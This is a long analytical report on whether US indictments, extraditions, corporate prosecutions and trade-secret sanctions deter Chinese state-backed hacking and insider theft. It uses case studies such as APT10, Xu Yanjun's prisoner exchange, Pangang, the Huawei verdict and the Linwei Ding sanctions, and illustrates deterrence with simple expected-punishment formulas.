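An untried indictment may still cost the hacker's agency something. Let q be the chance that the United States publicly charges the people behind an operation, R the cost of replacing them, T the cost of replacing tools that the charges expose, and D the diplomatic and economic harm to the state. If G is again the expected gain, the prospect of charges stops the operation when

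q × (R + T + D) > G

The chance q has been low. Machtiger cites a database of 155 suspected state operations that affected American targets between 2005 and 2020, 71 of them Chinese. He counts 15 indictments, though some covered several operations and the first came only in 2014. R is probably low too, because a state with the resources RAND describes can easily spare five officers. Only D could plausibly be as large as the value of a major commercial secret.

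The costs in this formula, and some effects that it leaves out, each lead to a different prediction.

| What the charge might do | What should follow if it works |
|---|---|
| Stop the hacker travelling safely | Skilled people avoid the work or demand more pay |
| Damage his career | Named hackers and companies leave the business |
| Expose tools and methods | Intrusions dip, then resume with new tools |
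| Put pressure on his government | The government restrains its hackers or negotiates |
| Give officials a basis for sanctions | Companies become wary of using stolen secrets |
| Warn potential victims | Attempts continue, but more of them fail |
| Strengthen a norm against commercial theft | Theft for companies falls while ordinary spying continues |

Indicted hackers risk arrest when they travel, since the United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries. This should worry a contractor who takes holidays abroad more than an officer who rarely leaves China. Indictments may also damage careers. Boyusec disbanded about a month after the charges, according to Hinck and Maurer, but its staff could have done the same work under another name.

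*Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that being labelled a criminal can itself deter hackers. It draws on research into informal sanctions, such as the loss of other people's respect, and applies it to hackers from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. It concludes that charges tend to deter people who hack for status and, less directly, those who do it for the thrill, but not those who do it for money. It acknowledges that the causal link is unproven. Another difficulty is that status depends on the audience. A PLA officer may care far more about his commander's opinion than the FBI's, and being wanted by the US might even improve his standing at work.

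Exposure can force hackers to change tools, but the disruption doesn't always last. The security company FireEye followed one Chinese group that had relied on the same tools since 2009. After a public report described one of them in late 2014, the group developed replacements that were harder to detect, while still using some of the exposed tools. Warning potential victims can work better. In August 2019, Chinese hackers tried to enter NASA's network through a known flaw and failed because NASA had already patched it (Avcioglu 2026, *Chinese-backed hackers targeted NASA, Fed, Justice Department, Senate*). But officials can warn people about a flaw without charging anyone, and Hinck and Maurer think a technical alert is a better way to do it than an indictment.

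### The fall in intrusions after 2014

The best opportunity to test the other predictions came soon after the first indictment. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) studied 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. These groups broke into networks 262 times from early 2013 to mid-2016, including 182 times in the United States. The number of active intrusions began to fall in mid-2014. FireEye put the fall at 90% over two years, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016).

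Thirteen of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them, though FireEye didn't see them take any data.

By late 2015, US officials were also saying that the PLA had cut back its theft of commercial secrets after the indictment. They had intelligence that FireEye lacked, but they published no figures, and some of them had an interest in showing that the charges had worked. The timing partly supports their claim, because the decline began within weeks or months of the indictment, but several other things changed in the same period.

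On September 25, 2015, President Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for the benefit of its companies. The decline had begun more than a year earlier, so the agreement can't have started it. FireEye saw a further drop before Xi's visit to Washington and suggested that China might have wanted to avoid bad publicity during the meeting.

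The threat of sanctions also came too late to start the decline. Obama authorised sanctions against hackers in April 2015, and by the end of August his officials were preparing them for Chinese companies and individuals. The threat explains the agreement much better, as the agreement followed within a month. Hinck and Maurer also partly credit the 2014 indictment, as one element of a longer campaign of pressure.

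Xi's reforms fit the timing of the decline in attacks about as well as the indictment does. The PLA's formal reorganisation, which put its hackers under a new Strategic Support Force, came only at the end of December 2015. But Xi had been pursuing corrupt officials since early 2013, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new group on internet policy. FireEye expected the reforms to reduce unauthorised hacking by people using state resources for their own purposes. American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye that Xi's policies had contributed to the decline, according to Sanger's *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (2016).

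Another possible cause is the arrest of Su Bin a month after the indictment. Hinck and Maurer cite later accounts in which Chinese officials took his arrest more seriously than the charges against the PLA officers. One of those accounts is a book co-written by John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's national security division at the time, so it isn't independent. If that account is correct, an arrest had more effect than an untried indictment, which is consistent with the research on the certainty of being caught.

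Public exposure alone evidently wasn't enough to cause the decline. In February 2013, a report that FireEye counts as its own identified Unit 61398 and described its thefts in detail, but the decline didn't begin until more than a year later. Either the criminal charges contributed or something else did.

The geographic evidence does not clearly support crediting the indictment with the decline in Chinese intrusions. If Chinese hackers had been afraid of American prosecutors, intrusions should have fallen mainly in the United States. FireEye reported an overall decline across the United States and 25 other countries, without separate trends for each. It did find one group that had apparently stopped attacking American organisations while continuing in Taiwan, India and Japan. Deterrence could explain that change, but so could new orders from Beijing.

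The hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so a 90% fall in its count could mean that hacking fell by 90%, or that hacking fell by less and FireEye detected a smaller share of it. For example, the count would fall by 90% if hacking halved while the share detected dropped from 50% to 10%. An indictment could cause both changes, because it can show hackers how investigators identified them. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, told Fortune (2016) that the company was still seeing intrusions, but not data theft "at such a volume as before". She added that it was difficult to know whether the intruders worked for the state or what they wanted.

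The decline was probably real, since officials and private companies both noticed it. The indictment may well have contributed, but nobody has been able to separate its effect from those of Xi's reforms and Su's arrest. There is stronger evidence that American pressure as a whole helped produce the 2015 agreement.

### The return of commercial hacking

In late 2017 and early 2018, American researchers began to report that Chinese hacking for trade secrets was increasing again, according to Hinck and Maurer. These reports came before the first tariffs of the trade war, so the trade war can't explain the increase. Some researchers thought China had moved the work from the PLA to the MSS. If they were right, the 2014 charges may have done more to persuade China to use different people, perhaps ones better at hiding, than to give up the thefts.

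The PLA did not stop hacking either. In 2020, US prosecutors charged PLA members with breaking into Equifax in 2017, three years after the first indictment, and stealing personal data on about 145 million Americans, along with trade secrets about the company's databases. The personal data was probably more useful to intelligence officers than to a Chinese competitor, so stealing it may not have violated the 2015 agreement.

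APT10 was a clearer violation. Its members allegedly broke into companies that run other firms' computer systems, which gave them a way into those firms' networks. Prosecutors said the wider campaign had lasted 12 years. In December 2018 the US government used the indictment to formally accuse China of breaking the agreement, and 12 allies issued statements criticising China. In this respect the charges supported an international norm against commercial hacking, which the G20 group of large economies, including China, had endorsed in November 2015. The norm gave the allies grounds to condemn the theft but did not prevent it.

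Since then, private contractors have become a larger part of Chinese hacking. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices and infected thousands of them. QTRouter then sent the hackers' traffic through infected devices near the target, so it seemed to come from ordinary local users. According to an FBI affidavit, the operator was a Nanjing company whose customers included the MSS and the PLA. The Whistler's *US Accuses China-Linked Hackers Of Breaching Federal, Military Networks* (2026) reports that the hackers allegedly included former PLA members who used their military connections to win contracts.

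The dates in the affidavit give little sign that indictments deter contractors. The group had been active since at least 2018. In September 2024 it broke into three Energy Department laboratories, and in March 2026, a year after the i-Soon charges, it tried and failed to enter the US Senate's network, according to The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*. Recruitment also seems to have continued. The company had recently advertised for engineers who could work on "large-scale penetration projects", The Indian Express' *How China-linked hackers targeted NASA, Senate and US critical networks* reports. If the dissertation is right that charges do least to deter people who hack for money, the growth of contracting has made indictments that never lead to trial less useful.

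Contractors are more exposed than officers. A security engineer who had studied the network told CNN that a business with paying customers leaves a paper trail. That makes investigators more likely to identify the people involved. Sanctions can also hurt a company that wants foreign customers or bank accounts.

The seizure immediately made both platforms inoperable, which an indictment would not have done. How long they stay down depends on how quickly the company can rebuild them. The announcement also showed why officials value the care that goes into a criminal charge. The first version described the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA as victims. *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department changed this to say that they were targets and that the hackers had breached only some of the organisations on its list.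 To indict anyone, prosecutors have to persuade a grand jury that there is probable cause, and they should be ready to prove every claim at trial.

### Was the strategy a failure?

Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, called the strategy "a magnificent failure". They mainly argue that travel limits and embarrassment for a few individuals are tiny harms compared with the billions of dollars that China gains from the thefts. They think better concealment and Xi's campaign against unauthorised hacking are more likely than the indictments to explain the apparent slowdown. They also argue that charges without punishment can make matters worse, because publicising a huge loss and then doing little about it shows other countries that the United States is unable or unwilling to respond.

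They limit their claim to whether the indictments achieved their stated aims, judging by the public record, and accept that trade measures or secret operations might be working alongside the indictments.

The strategy's defenders had been much more hopeful in November 2015, when James Lewis, a Washington expert on cybersecurity, said the indictments had had "an amazing effect in China, more than we could have hoped for". That was a reasonable view two months after the Obama-Xi agreement, but it looks too optimistic after what followed. Justice Department officials make a more durable argument, that charging hackers is better than saying nothing. John Demers, who later held Carlin's post, said that, given the choice, the department would charge states' hackers rather than watch those states break the rules. Some officials also fear that not charging anyone would suggest that the United States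 tolerates state hacking.

Goldsmith and Williams worry about the reverse, that charging people and then doing nothing looks weak. Either view could be right, and neither side has evidence of how a foreign government interpreted a particular indictment or the absence of one.

Hinck and Maurer are sometimes counted among the defenders of indictments, but they agree that charges alone don't do states enough harm to stop them. They compare countering state hackers to fighting organised crime, where police reduce the gains and make arrests when they can, but don't expect the crime to end. By that standard, a disbanded company or a hacker who has to abandon his tools counts as a success. They also warn that repeated charges may lose their effect. They mention an experiment in Israeli day-care centres, where fining parents for collecting their children late made them late more often, because they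 came to treat the fine as a price. An intelligence service could come to see the occasional indictment the same way.

Continued theft doesn't prove that the charges had no effect, because there might have been more theft without them. But the burden of proof should fall on people who claim a deterrent effect, and their best example is the period from 2014 to 2016, when Chinese leaders had reason to think that sanctions would come next. In December 2018, by contrast, the Treasury blocked a proposal to announce sanctions alongside the APT10 charges, apparently for fear of upsetting trade talks. The comparison suggests that an indictment puts the most pressure on a government when harsher penalties seem likely to follow.

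Other countries' responses support the same conclusion. Russian military hackers went on to attack the organisations investigating Russia's use of chemical weapons and its doping of athletes. In October 2018, a month after US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over attacks including the Sony Pictures hack, the FBI warned that North Korea would continue to target financial institutions. Both countries were already under heavy sanctions and had less trade with the United States to lose than China did.

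### Which hackers to charge

Machtiger would keep indictments but use them more selectively. Under his proposal, prosecutors would always charge hackers who work for a state without being its employees. They would charge a state's own officers only if the operation was not a legitimate state activity and it harmed Americans or organisations outside the government. He counts ordinary espionage as legitimate, but probably not theft for commercial gain. Foreign officers who stole only from US government networks would therefore not face charges, and American diplomats and intelligence agencies would respond instead.

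This would save effort and make clearer what the United States objects to. Machtiger adds that it might encourage states to use their own officers instead of contractors, which would make their hacking easier for US intelligence to follow.

It is hard to decide whether a theft from an AI lab is commercial. His test would favour charges if PLA officers stole model weights and gave them to a Chinese company to sell. But if they stole the same weights for military planning, they could call it ordinary espionage, even though the victim was a private business. FireEye had this problem with stolen navigation technology, which could serve an army or a manufacturer. The 2015 agreement has the same weakness, because it covers only theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage. Section 1831 of the Economic Espionage Act is broader and also covers theft that gives a foreign government a strategic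 or tactical benefit. Prosecutors could therefore charge the officers in either case, but if the theft was for military planning, they would find it harder to say that China had broken the agreement.

### Retaliation and other costs

Chinese leaders responded mildly to an indictment in 2014 by suspending talks. A more serious response would be to charge American hackers. Hinck and Maurer reported in 2020 that no adversary had yet brought criminal charges against US officials over hacking, although Russia had blacklisted Justice Department officials for helping to seize a Russian hacker in the Maldives.

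China has since moved closer to doing so. In April 2025 police in the city of Harbin named three people as NSA agents, accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games and offered rewards for help in catching them. This came about six weeks after the i-Soon charges and may have been retaliation, but China had other reasons to be angry with the United States that month, including a steep rise in tariffs. Outsiders can't easily check the accusation, because China's police didn't have to test their evidence before an independent court.

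The practical risk to such people is probably smaller than the risk to a named Chinese hacker, because few countries would hand an American over to China. But Machtiger notes that critics have accused China and Russia of abusing Interpol's red notices, which ask police around the world to locate a wanted person. Even an unjustified notice can lead to a lost visa, trouble with banks and large legal bills. A former NSA hacker who now works on an AI lab's security team might have to reconsider attending a conference in a country friendly to China. The United States also carries out many hacking operations, so it has a lot to lose if charging foreign hackers becomes normal.

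Indictments can also reveal how investigators work. After prosecutors charged six Russian military hackers in October 2020, a journalist worked out that the photographs on their wanted posters had probably come from a Russian face-recognition website. The hackers' service could respond by removing its officers' pictures from such sites. The FBI can lose more if bringing charges means giving up a source that is still producing information. The FBI watched one network of Russian spies in the United States for more than a decade before arresting them in 2010, and would have learned far less if it had charged them at the start.

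## What happens when a state operator is arrested abroad or a Chinese company is tried?

Most indicted state operators stay in countries that won't hand them over, but a few have travelled abroad and ended up in US custody. US prosecutors have also tried Chinese companies that allegedly received stolen secrets. Courts can't imprison a company, but the company may have customers, suppliers or property abroad.

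### The MSS officer who went to Belgium

Xu Yanjun was an officer in a provincial branch of the MSS, the Chinese intelligence service, who recruited people with access to foreign aerospace technology. In 2017 he arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines, to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, and later asked him for technical information. By early 2018 the FBI was directing the engineer's correspondence with Xu. The engineer said he would be travelling to Europe for work, and Xu agreed to meet him in Belgium. Police arrested Xu there on April 1, 2018, and Belgium extradited him that October. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*, he was the first Chinese government officer to face trial in the United States after extradition.

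A jury convicted him in November 2021 of attempting and conspiring to commit both economic espionage and trade secret theft. Because the charges were attempt and conspiracy, the FBI never had to let him obtain a real secret. A year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

Xu had served about a third of his sentence when President Biden commuted it to time served in November 2024, citing the national interest in *Executive Grant of Clemency*. The United States exchanged Xu and two other prisoners for three Americans held in China. One was Ji Chaoqun, a US Army reservist serving eight years for acting as a Chinese agent under Xu's direction. The other was a doctoral student convicted of child pornography offences.

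By November 27, 2024, when the White House announced the Americans' release, Xu had been in custody since his arrest for six years and almost eight months, about a third of his 20-year sentence. With full credit for good behaviour, he would otherwise have served about 17 years, so the exchange shortened his imprisonment by roughly ten years.

### How an exchange changes the expected penalty

A state that can bring its officers home offsets part of their punishment in advance. Let F be the sentence, x the chance of an exchange, and t the share of the sentence that the prisoner serves before it happens. If he gets no other reduction, the prison term he should expect after conviction is

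F × (1 − x × (1 − t))

Suppose an officer faces a 20-year sentence and thinks he has an even chance of being exchanged after serving a third of it, as Xu was. He should expect to serve 20 × (1 − 0.5 × 2/3), or about 13 years. If he is certain of the exchange, he should expect to serve just under seven.

Seven years is still a heavy penalty, more than three times the average of 25 months that convicted defendants with Chinese names received in the *Cardozo Law Review* study. An exchange also removes the last part of a sentence, which is probably the part that deters least. But the deterrent effect depends heavily on how soon the exchange comes. The Russian agents whom the FBI arrested in June 2010 were back in Russia within two weeks, and an officer who expected such a quick exchange would have little reason to fear prison.

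Exchanges also give China a reason to detain foreigners, who can include citizens of the country that made the arrest. In August 2014, about five weeks after Canadian police arrested the businessman Su Bin at the request of the United States, China detained a Canadian couple who ran a café near the North Korean border. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, and China detained two more Canadians nine days later. They came home in 2021 in what The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* calls a prisoner swap, and the United States dropped its case against Meng. China denied taking hostages, but a government that expects this response may hesitate to make the next arrest.

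Biden's clemency grant requires Xu to stay out of the United States, and a president can reinstate the original sentence if Xu breaks the grant's conditions. The MSS can still employ him in China, but he lost more than six years of his career, and foreign security services now know his face and methods, so the arrest removed him from the work he was doing.

### A businessman in Canada and a contractor in Milan

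Police in British Columbia arrested Su Bin, who had pointed military hackers to files on the C-17 transport plane and two fighter jets. He stayed in Canada for more than a year and a half before agreeing to go to the United States in February 2016. He pleaded guilty the next month, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

The most recent case is that of Xu Zewei (no known relation to Xu Yanjun). Prosecutors allege that he hacked American universities and other organisations in 2020 and 2021 on the orders of MSS officers in Shanghai, while working for a company there called Powerock. The US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* alleges that in February 2020 Xu told an officer he had broken into the network of a research university in Texas. Three days later, it alleges, the officer told him to open the mailboxes of particular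 scientists working on COVID-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had their contents. Prosecutors also accuse him of taking part in the campaign that Microsoft called Hafnium, in which hackers used flaws in its Exchange email software to enter more than 12,700 American organisations.

A grand jury indicted Xu in November 2023, but prosecutors kept the charges secret. Italian police arrested him in July 2025 as he left a plane from China, according to *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*, from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas. He had come to Milan on holiday. Italy extradited him in late April 2026, more than six years after the first alleged break-in.

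Xu faces nine counts of fraud, computer hacking and identity theft, with maximum terms totaling 97 years. None is for trade secret theft. Nextgov's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state-backed hacker to US* reports that he denies the allegations through a lawyer and that his family says he is only a technician at an IT company. In April he was in custody awaiting a jury trial scheduled for July 6, 2026, according to *Обвиняемый в кибершпионаже китаец предстанет перед судом в Хьюстоне* (2026), by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. In October the State Department offered $10 million for information on the whereabouts of his co-defendant, Zhang Yu. Greig's (2026) report that month, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*, describes Xu's arrest and extradition but mentions no plea or verdict, so the charges against him appear to remain unproven.

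| | Su Bin | Xu Yanjun | Xu Zewei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Businessman who advised military hackers | MSS officer | Alleged contract hacker for the MSS |
| Arrest | Canada, June 2014 | Belgium, April 2018 | Italy, July 2025 |
| Arrival in the United States | February 2016 | October 2018 | April 2026 |
| Result | 46-month sentence | 20-year sentence, ended by an exchange after almost seven years | Denies the charges |

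All three men were in a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States and was willing to use it. Had they stayed in China, they would almost certainly be free. For a state operator, the chance of arrest in the expected-punishment model is therefore

a = v × h

where v is the chance that he visits a country that might extradite him, and h the chance that it arrests him and hands him over. Publishing an indictment lowers v, because it tells him to stay at home. Keeping it secret leaves v alone, as Xu Zewei's trip shows, but secret charges can't warn victims or put pressure on a government. Prosecutors have to choose between these benefits for each suspect. Secrecy will usually pay off more with contractors, who are likelier than officers to travel.

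After the extradition, a senior FBI official said that other contractors "face the same risk". Xu's behaviour suggests that they may not think about it much. If the allegations are true, he began hacking about two years after Xu Yanjun's arrest in Belgium. He then flew to Italy four years after the United States and its allies had publicly blamed the MSS for Hafnium. He is only one case, and more cautious hackers may have stayed at home. But a hacker who avoids foreign travel can keep hacking, so his fear of arrest would prevent no thefts and would deprive the United States of a chance to catch him.

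### Pangang and fourteen years of preliminaries

Some thefts have a commercial customer, which may have paid for the secret and stands to gain the most from it. In the Pangang case, prosecutors tried to punish both the supplier and the alleged customer. A jury convicted the supplier, California engineer Walter Liew, over DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in products such as paint and paper. Chinese officials had wanted an efficient way to make it since the early 1990s. According to the indictment, Liew signed contracts worth about $28 million with companies in the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, from 1998 to 2011 and supplied them with DuPont's technology. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in July 2014.

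The law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes the prosecution of the customer, Pangang. Prosecutors charged Pangang and three subsidiaries in 2012, the first time they had used the Economic Espionage Act against a company owned by the Chinese government. They then spent years trying to deliver the summonses. The federal rules required them to mail a copy to a US address, which the companies did not have. Prosecutors tried delivering the papers to an American affiliate, but the trial judge repeatedly held that this was not enough.

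A 2016 rule change, prompted partly by this case, let prosecutors serve a foreign organisation by any means that gives it notice. Prosecutors handed the summonses to the companies' American lawyers, who were in court to argue that their clients had not been served. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit appeals court declined to overturn a ruling that this was sufficient service.

Pangang then claimed the immunity that protects foreign governments from American courts. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act extends that immunity to a government's "instrumentalities". The Economic Espionage Act, which covers theft intended to benefit such instrumentalities, defines the word differently. A company qualifies under the espionage law if a government substantially controls or sponsors it, but qualifies for immunity only if the government directly owns a majority of it. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that the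 Pangang companies had not shown such ownership. They then claimed an older immunity based on judges' decisions, and lost in 2025 because they had not shown that they did work comparable to a government agency's.

Under these rulings, prosecutors can treat a Chinese company as part of the state when they prove economic espionage and as an ordinary business when it claims immunity, as long as the state owns it through another company. If the espionage and immunity definitions had been the same, proving that a company was a foreign instrumentality would also have helped it claim immunity.

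The trial began on July 7, 2026. Six days later the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the charges with prejudice, which means it can never bring them again, and she agreed the same day. The department gave no reason. Sidley notes that the government's burden of proof was formidable because the conduct crossed borders and went back decades. But prosecutors knew that before the trial, so something may have gone wrong with a witness or a document. The administration may also have had diplomatic motives. No public evidence establishes why the department dropped the charges.

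Pangang paid for 14 years of litigation and received no sentence, while Liew got 15 years for selling the technology. An engineer tempted to sell secrets to a Chinese state company therefore has reason to fear prison. A manager at that company would learn that prosecution is expensive and slow, and that staying out of American courts for as long as possible can help the company avoid a sentence.

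### The Huawei verdict

On November 24, 2026, a jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts after a trial that began in September. Huawei makes telephone network equipment and smartphones, and has become an important Chinese alternative to Nvidia for AI chips. JURIST's *US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei* (2025) reports that the company had pleaded not guilty, calling itself "a prosecutorial target in search of a crime".

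| Charge | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Racketeering conspiracy | Not guilty |
| Conspiracy to obstruct justice | Not guilty |
| Conspiracy to steal trade secrets | Guilty |
| All remaining counts, which covered fraud, money laundering and breaches of US sanctions | Guilty |

*Huawei convicted of money laundering, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and fraud* (Morales, 2026) gives the same totals. The verdict is only partly about stolen technology, because several convictions concern Huawei's business in countries such as Iran and North Korea and what the company told banks and officials about that business.

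Prosecutors used racketeering, the most serious charge, to argue that Huawei had grown by systematically stealing from competitors and partners, with its leaders' involvement. They described internet routers with source code copied from Cisco, a man who slipped into a rival's booth at a Chicago trade show to photograph its circuits, and an employee who took a robotic arm from a competitor's lab to measure it. Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, blamed isolated misconduct by a few of its more than 200,000 employees and said much of the material was already public. He called the acquittal on the racketeering charge a "profound rejection" of the prosecutors' account. The jurors may have rejected that account, or they may only have found that one legal element of racketeering was missing. They did find that Huawei had conspired to steal trade secrets.

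Huawei said after the verdict that no court had ever found it liable for wilful theft of intellectual property or ordered it to pay damages for trade secrets. The wording is narrow enough to be consistent with the outcome of a 2019 case in Texas. The Business Times' *US jury rules that Huawei stole trade secrets* reports that the jury found Huawei had stolen secrets from CNEX Labs, a start-up co-founded by a former Huawei employee, but awarded no damages because Huawei had not profited.

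The penalty could run to billions of dollars, but the judge won't impose it until September 2027, and Huawei plans to appeal. The copied Cisco code appeared in Huawei's software more than two decades ago. Such a long delay makes a fine much cheaper. For example, a company that discounts future costs at 8% a year, an illustrative but typical rate, would value a fine due in 20 years at about a fifth of its amount. No individual stood trial, so the verdict doesn't punish the executives who ran the company at the time.

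Huawei fought the case through a long trial, which suggests that a conviction matters to it. The verdict's effect on its business is hard to predict, because the United States had already barred it from selling equipment to American carriers, leaving it few American sales to lose, and allies including Britain and Canada had restricted it too.

The trial also overlapped with a summit in Shenzhen attended by Presidents Trump and Xi, but the Justice Department continued the prosecution. If the department dropped the Pangang case four months earlier to please Beijing, it was not applying that policy consistently.

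### Sanctions without a trial

The US government can sanction the beneficiary of a theft when the courts can't reach it. The law firm Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* presents sanctions as a response to the weakness of lawsuits and prosecutions against people overseas. The main statute is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which took effect on January 5, 2023.

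Under the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president reports to Congress at least once a year on foreign people and organisations that knowingly took part in a significant theft of American trade secrets or benefited from one. "Knowingly" includes cases where someone should have known. The theft must have happened on or after the day the Act requiring these reports took effect, and must pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president can also name those who gave the theft significant support, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved.

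Once the president has named an organisation, he must impose at least five of 12 measures on it, unless he waives them in the national interest. He can freeze its property in the United States, forbid banking transactions under US jurisdiction, and stop Americans from investing in it. He can also restrict its access to American technology or deny visas to its senior officers. A foreign individual automatically has his assets frozen and loses any US visa. None of this requires a jury's agreement or proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Act expires in January 2030.

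The government took three years to use this sanctions power. According to King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the government imposed the first sanctions on February 24, 2026. It sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian whose company trades in ways of breaking into software, along with the company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates.

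On October 19 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Act for their connection to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. UDN's *美制裁中國籍前Google工程師相關公司 北京促撤回措施*, a Taiwanese report, lists them as Ding's start-up Zhisuan and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that runs a start-up programme. The department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

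The Act avoids the timing problem that defeated the economic espionage charges against Ding, which the Justice Department is now trying to restore on appeal. The Act requires only that Zhisuan later benefited from a theft committed after the law took effect, regardless of what Ding intended when he copied the files.

MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus is trying to have the sanctions lifted. The indictment of Ding alleged only that an incubator had agreed to invest, so both accounts could be true if the parties never completed the deal. At a trial, the government would have had to prove its version before punishing anyone. China's commerce ministry also objected and threatened unspecified "necessary measures".

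### Do listings hurt?

It is too early to know what the October sanctions have done, but the US government has been blacklisting Chinese technology companies under other laws for years, in some cases partly over stolen secrets. In December 2020 the Commerce Department added 59 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which restricts their purchases of American goods and technology. According to a State Department announcement reproduced in STL News' *U.S. Imposes New Sanctions on People’s Republic of China Actors*, the reasons for listing 19 of them included more than a dozen thefts of trade secrets.

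Several companies have found ways around the restrictions, and TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* describes two cases. After the United States listed the server maker Sugon in 2019, its executives set up a new firm, Nettrix, with Sugon's technology and customers, including Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. When the government listed the parent company of Inspur, another server maker, in 2023, American suppliers soon resumed business with its subsidiaries. The government eventually listed Nettrix and those subsidiaries too, but the delay gave them time to keep buying.

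Companies also tend to say that such restrictions hardly affect them. When the Treasury barred Americans from investing in eight Chinese technology firms in December 2021, several replied that the effect on their business would be small (UDN's *美再將8家陸企列黑名單 多家回應：無影響*). They had an obvious interest in reassuring customers. But one of them, Leon Technology, pointed out that it did no business in the American market, and a ban on American investment can't do much harm to such a company.

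Being put on the Commerce Department's Entity List has seriously damaged companies that depended on American supplies. The clearest case involving trade secrets is Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory chip maker. The department listed it in autumn 2018, and days later prosecutors unsealed charges that it had conspired to steal designs from the American company Micron. Jinhua's American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers, its Taiwanese partner suspended their joint work, and its plans for mass production stalled. The listing hurt Jinhua far more than the prosecution, which ended in February 2024 when a federal judge acquitted the company because the government had not proved the theft.

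Huawei also suffered after the United States cut off its supply of advanced chips. Its revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021, although part of the fall came from selling one of its phone brands. It has since recovered much of that revenue and begun making AI chips. Export controls can therefore do serious financial harm, but they also give a large company a reason to stop depending on American suppliers, which makes the next listing less effective.

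Zhisuan probably has little to lose, since the judge in Ding's case doubted that it could get started. MiraclePlus has more to lose because it has backed some of China's most promising start-ups. Two of them are considering selling shares in Hong Kong, where many international investors would be wary of a sanctioned shareholder. MiraclePlus quickly tried to get off the list, which suggests that it expects the sanctions to hurt it. Other investors may now ask a founder where his technology came from before they fund him. A thief in Ding's position, with files but no product, depends on such investors, so the threat of sanctions could reduce what he expects to gain even if he doesn't expect to be caught.

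## Does the law deter an employee who is working for a foreign state?

The FBI can arrest an employee who steals for a foreign government as easily as one who steals for himself. But the foreign government can pay him, help him avoid detection, get him out of the country and threaten his relatives. To deter him, the threat of prison therefore has to outweigh more than it would for a thief who acts alone.

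### What a foreign government can offer or threaten

A recruited insider usually hands the secret over, so his gain is whatever the state gives him for it. Call that M, counting both money and any job the state promises him. P is again the chance of punishment and F the penalty. K is what the state's support after a conviction would be worth to him, and C the harm he expects if he refuses. The law deters him when

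P × (F − K) > M + C

A foreign state can change every term except F.

The best-known precedent at a technology company involved Twitter. The US Department of Justice alleged that in 2014 and 2015 Saudi officials persuaded two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, to obtain private data about critics of the Saudi government. Prosecutors said $100,000 for Abouammo went to a bank account in Lebanon, according to The Register (2019). That sum would be a poor offer to many AI engineers. Xuechen Li, the engineer xAI sued, had allegedly received millions of dollars in stock. A foreign state might do better to offer a lab researcher something he can't buy, such as a senior post in his home country.

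The foreign state might also threaten the employee. CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* notes that Chinese citizens are legally obliged to help their country's intelligence services when asked. An engineer whose parents live in China may fear what will happen to them if he refuses. In American law, a defence of duress generally requires a threat of imminent death or serious injury and no reasonable chance to escape it, for example by going to the police. A hint that his sister may lose her job doesn't qualify, although a judge can consider it at sentencing.

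A state can also lower the chance of punishment. Twitter confronted Alzabarah in December 2015. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial. Abouammo stayed in the United States, where a jury convicted him in 2022 and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

The invented figures used earlier for a self-motivated insider gave a 14% chance of punishment. Suppose that a foreign service's training halves the chance of detection and its escape plan halves the chance of arrest. The chance of punishment becomes

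0.25 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.035

A court would have to impose a sentence four times as long to restore the expected prison term, but the maximum sentence for economic espionage is only one and a half times the maximum for trade secret theft.

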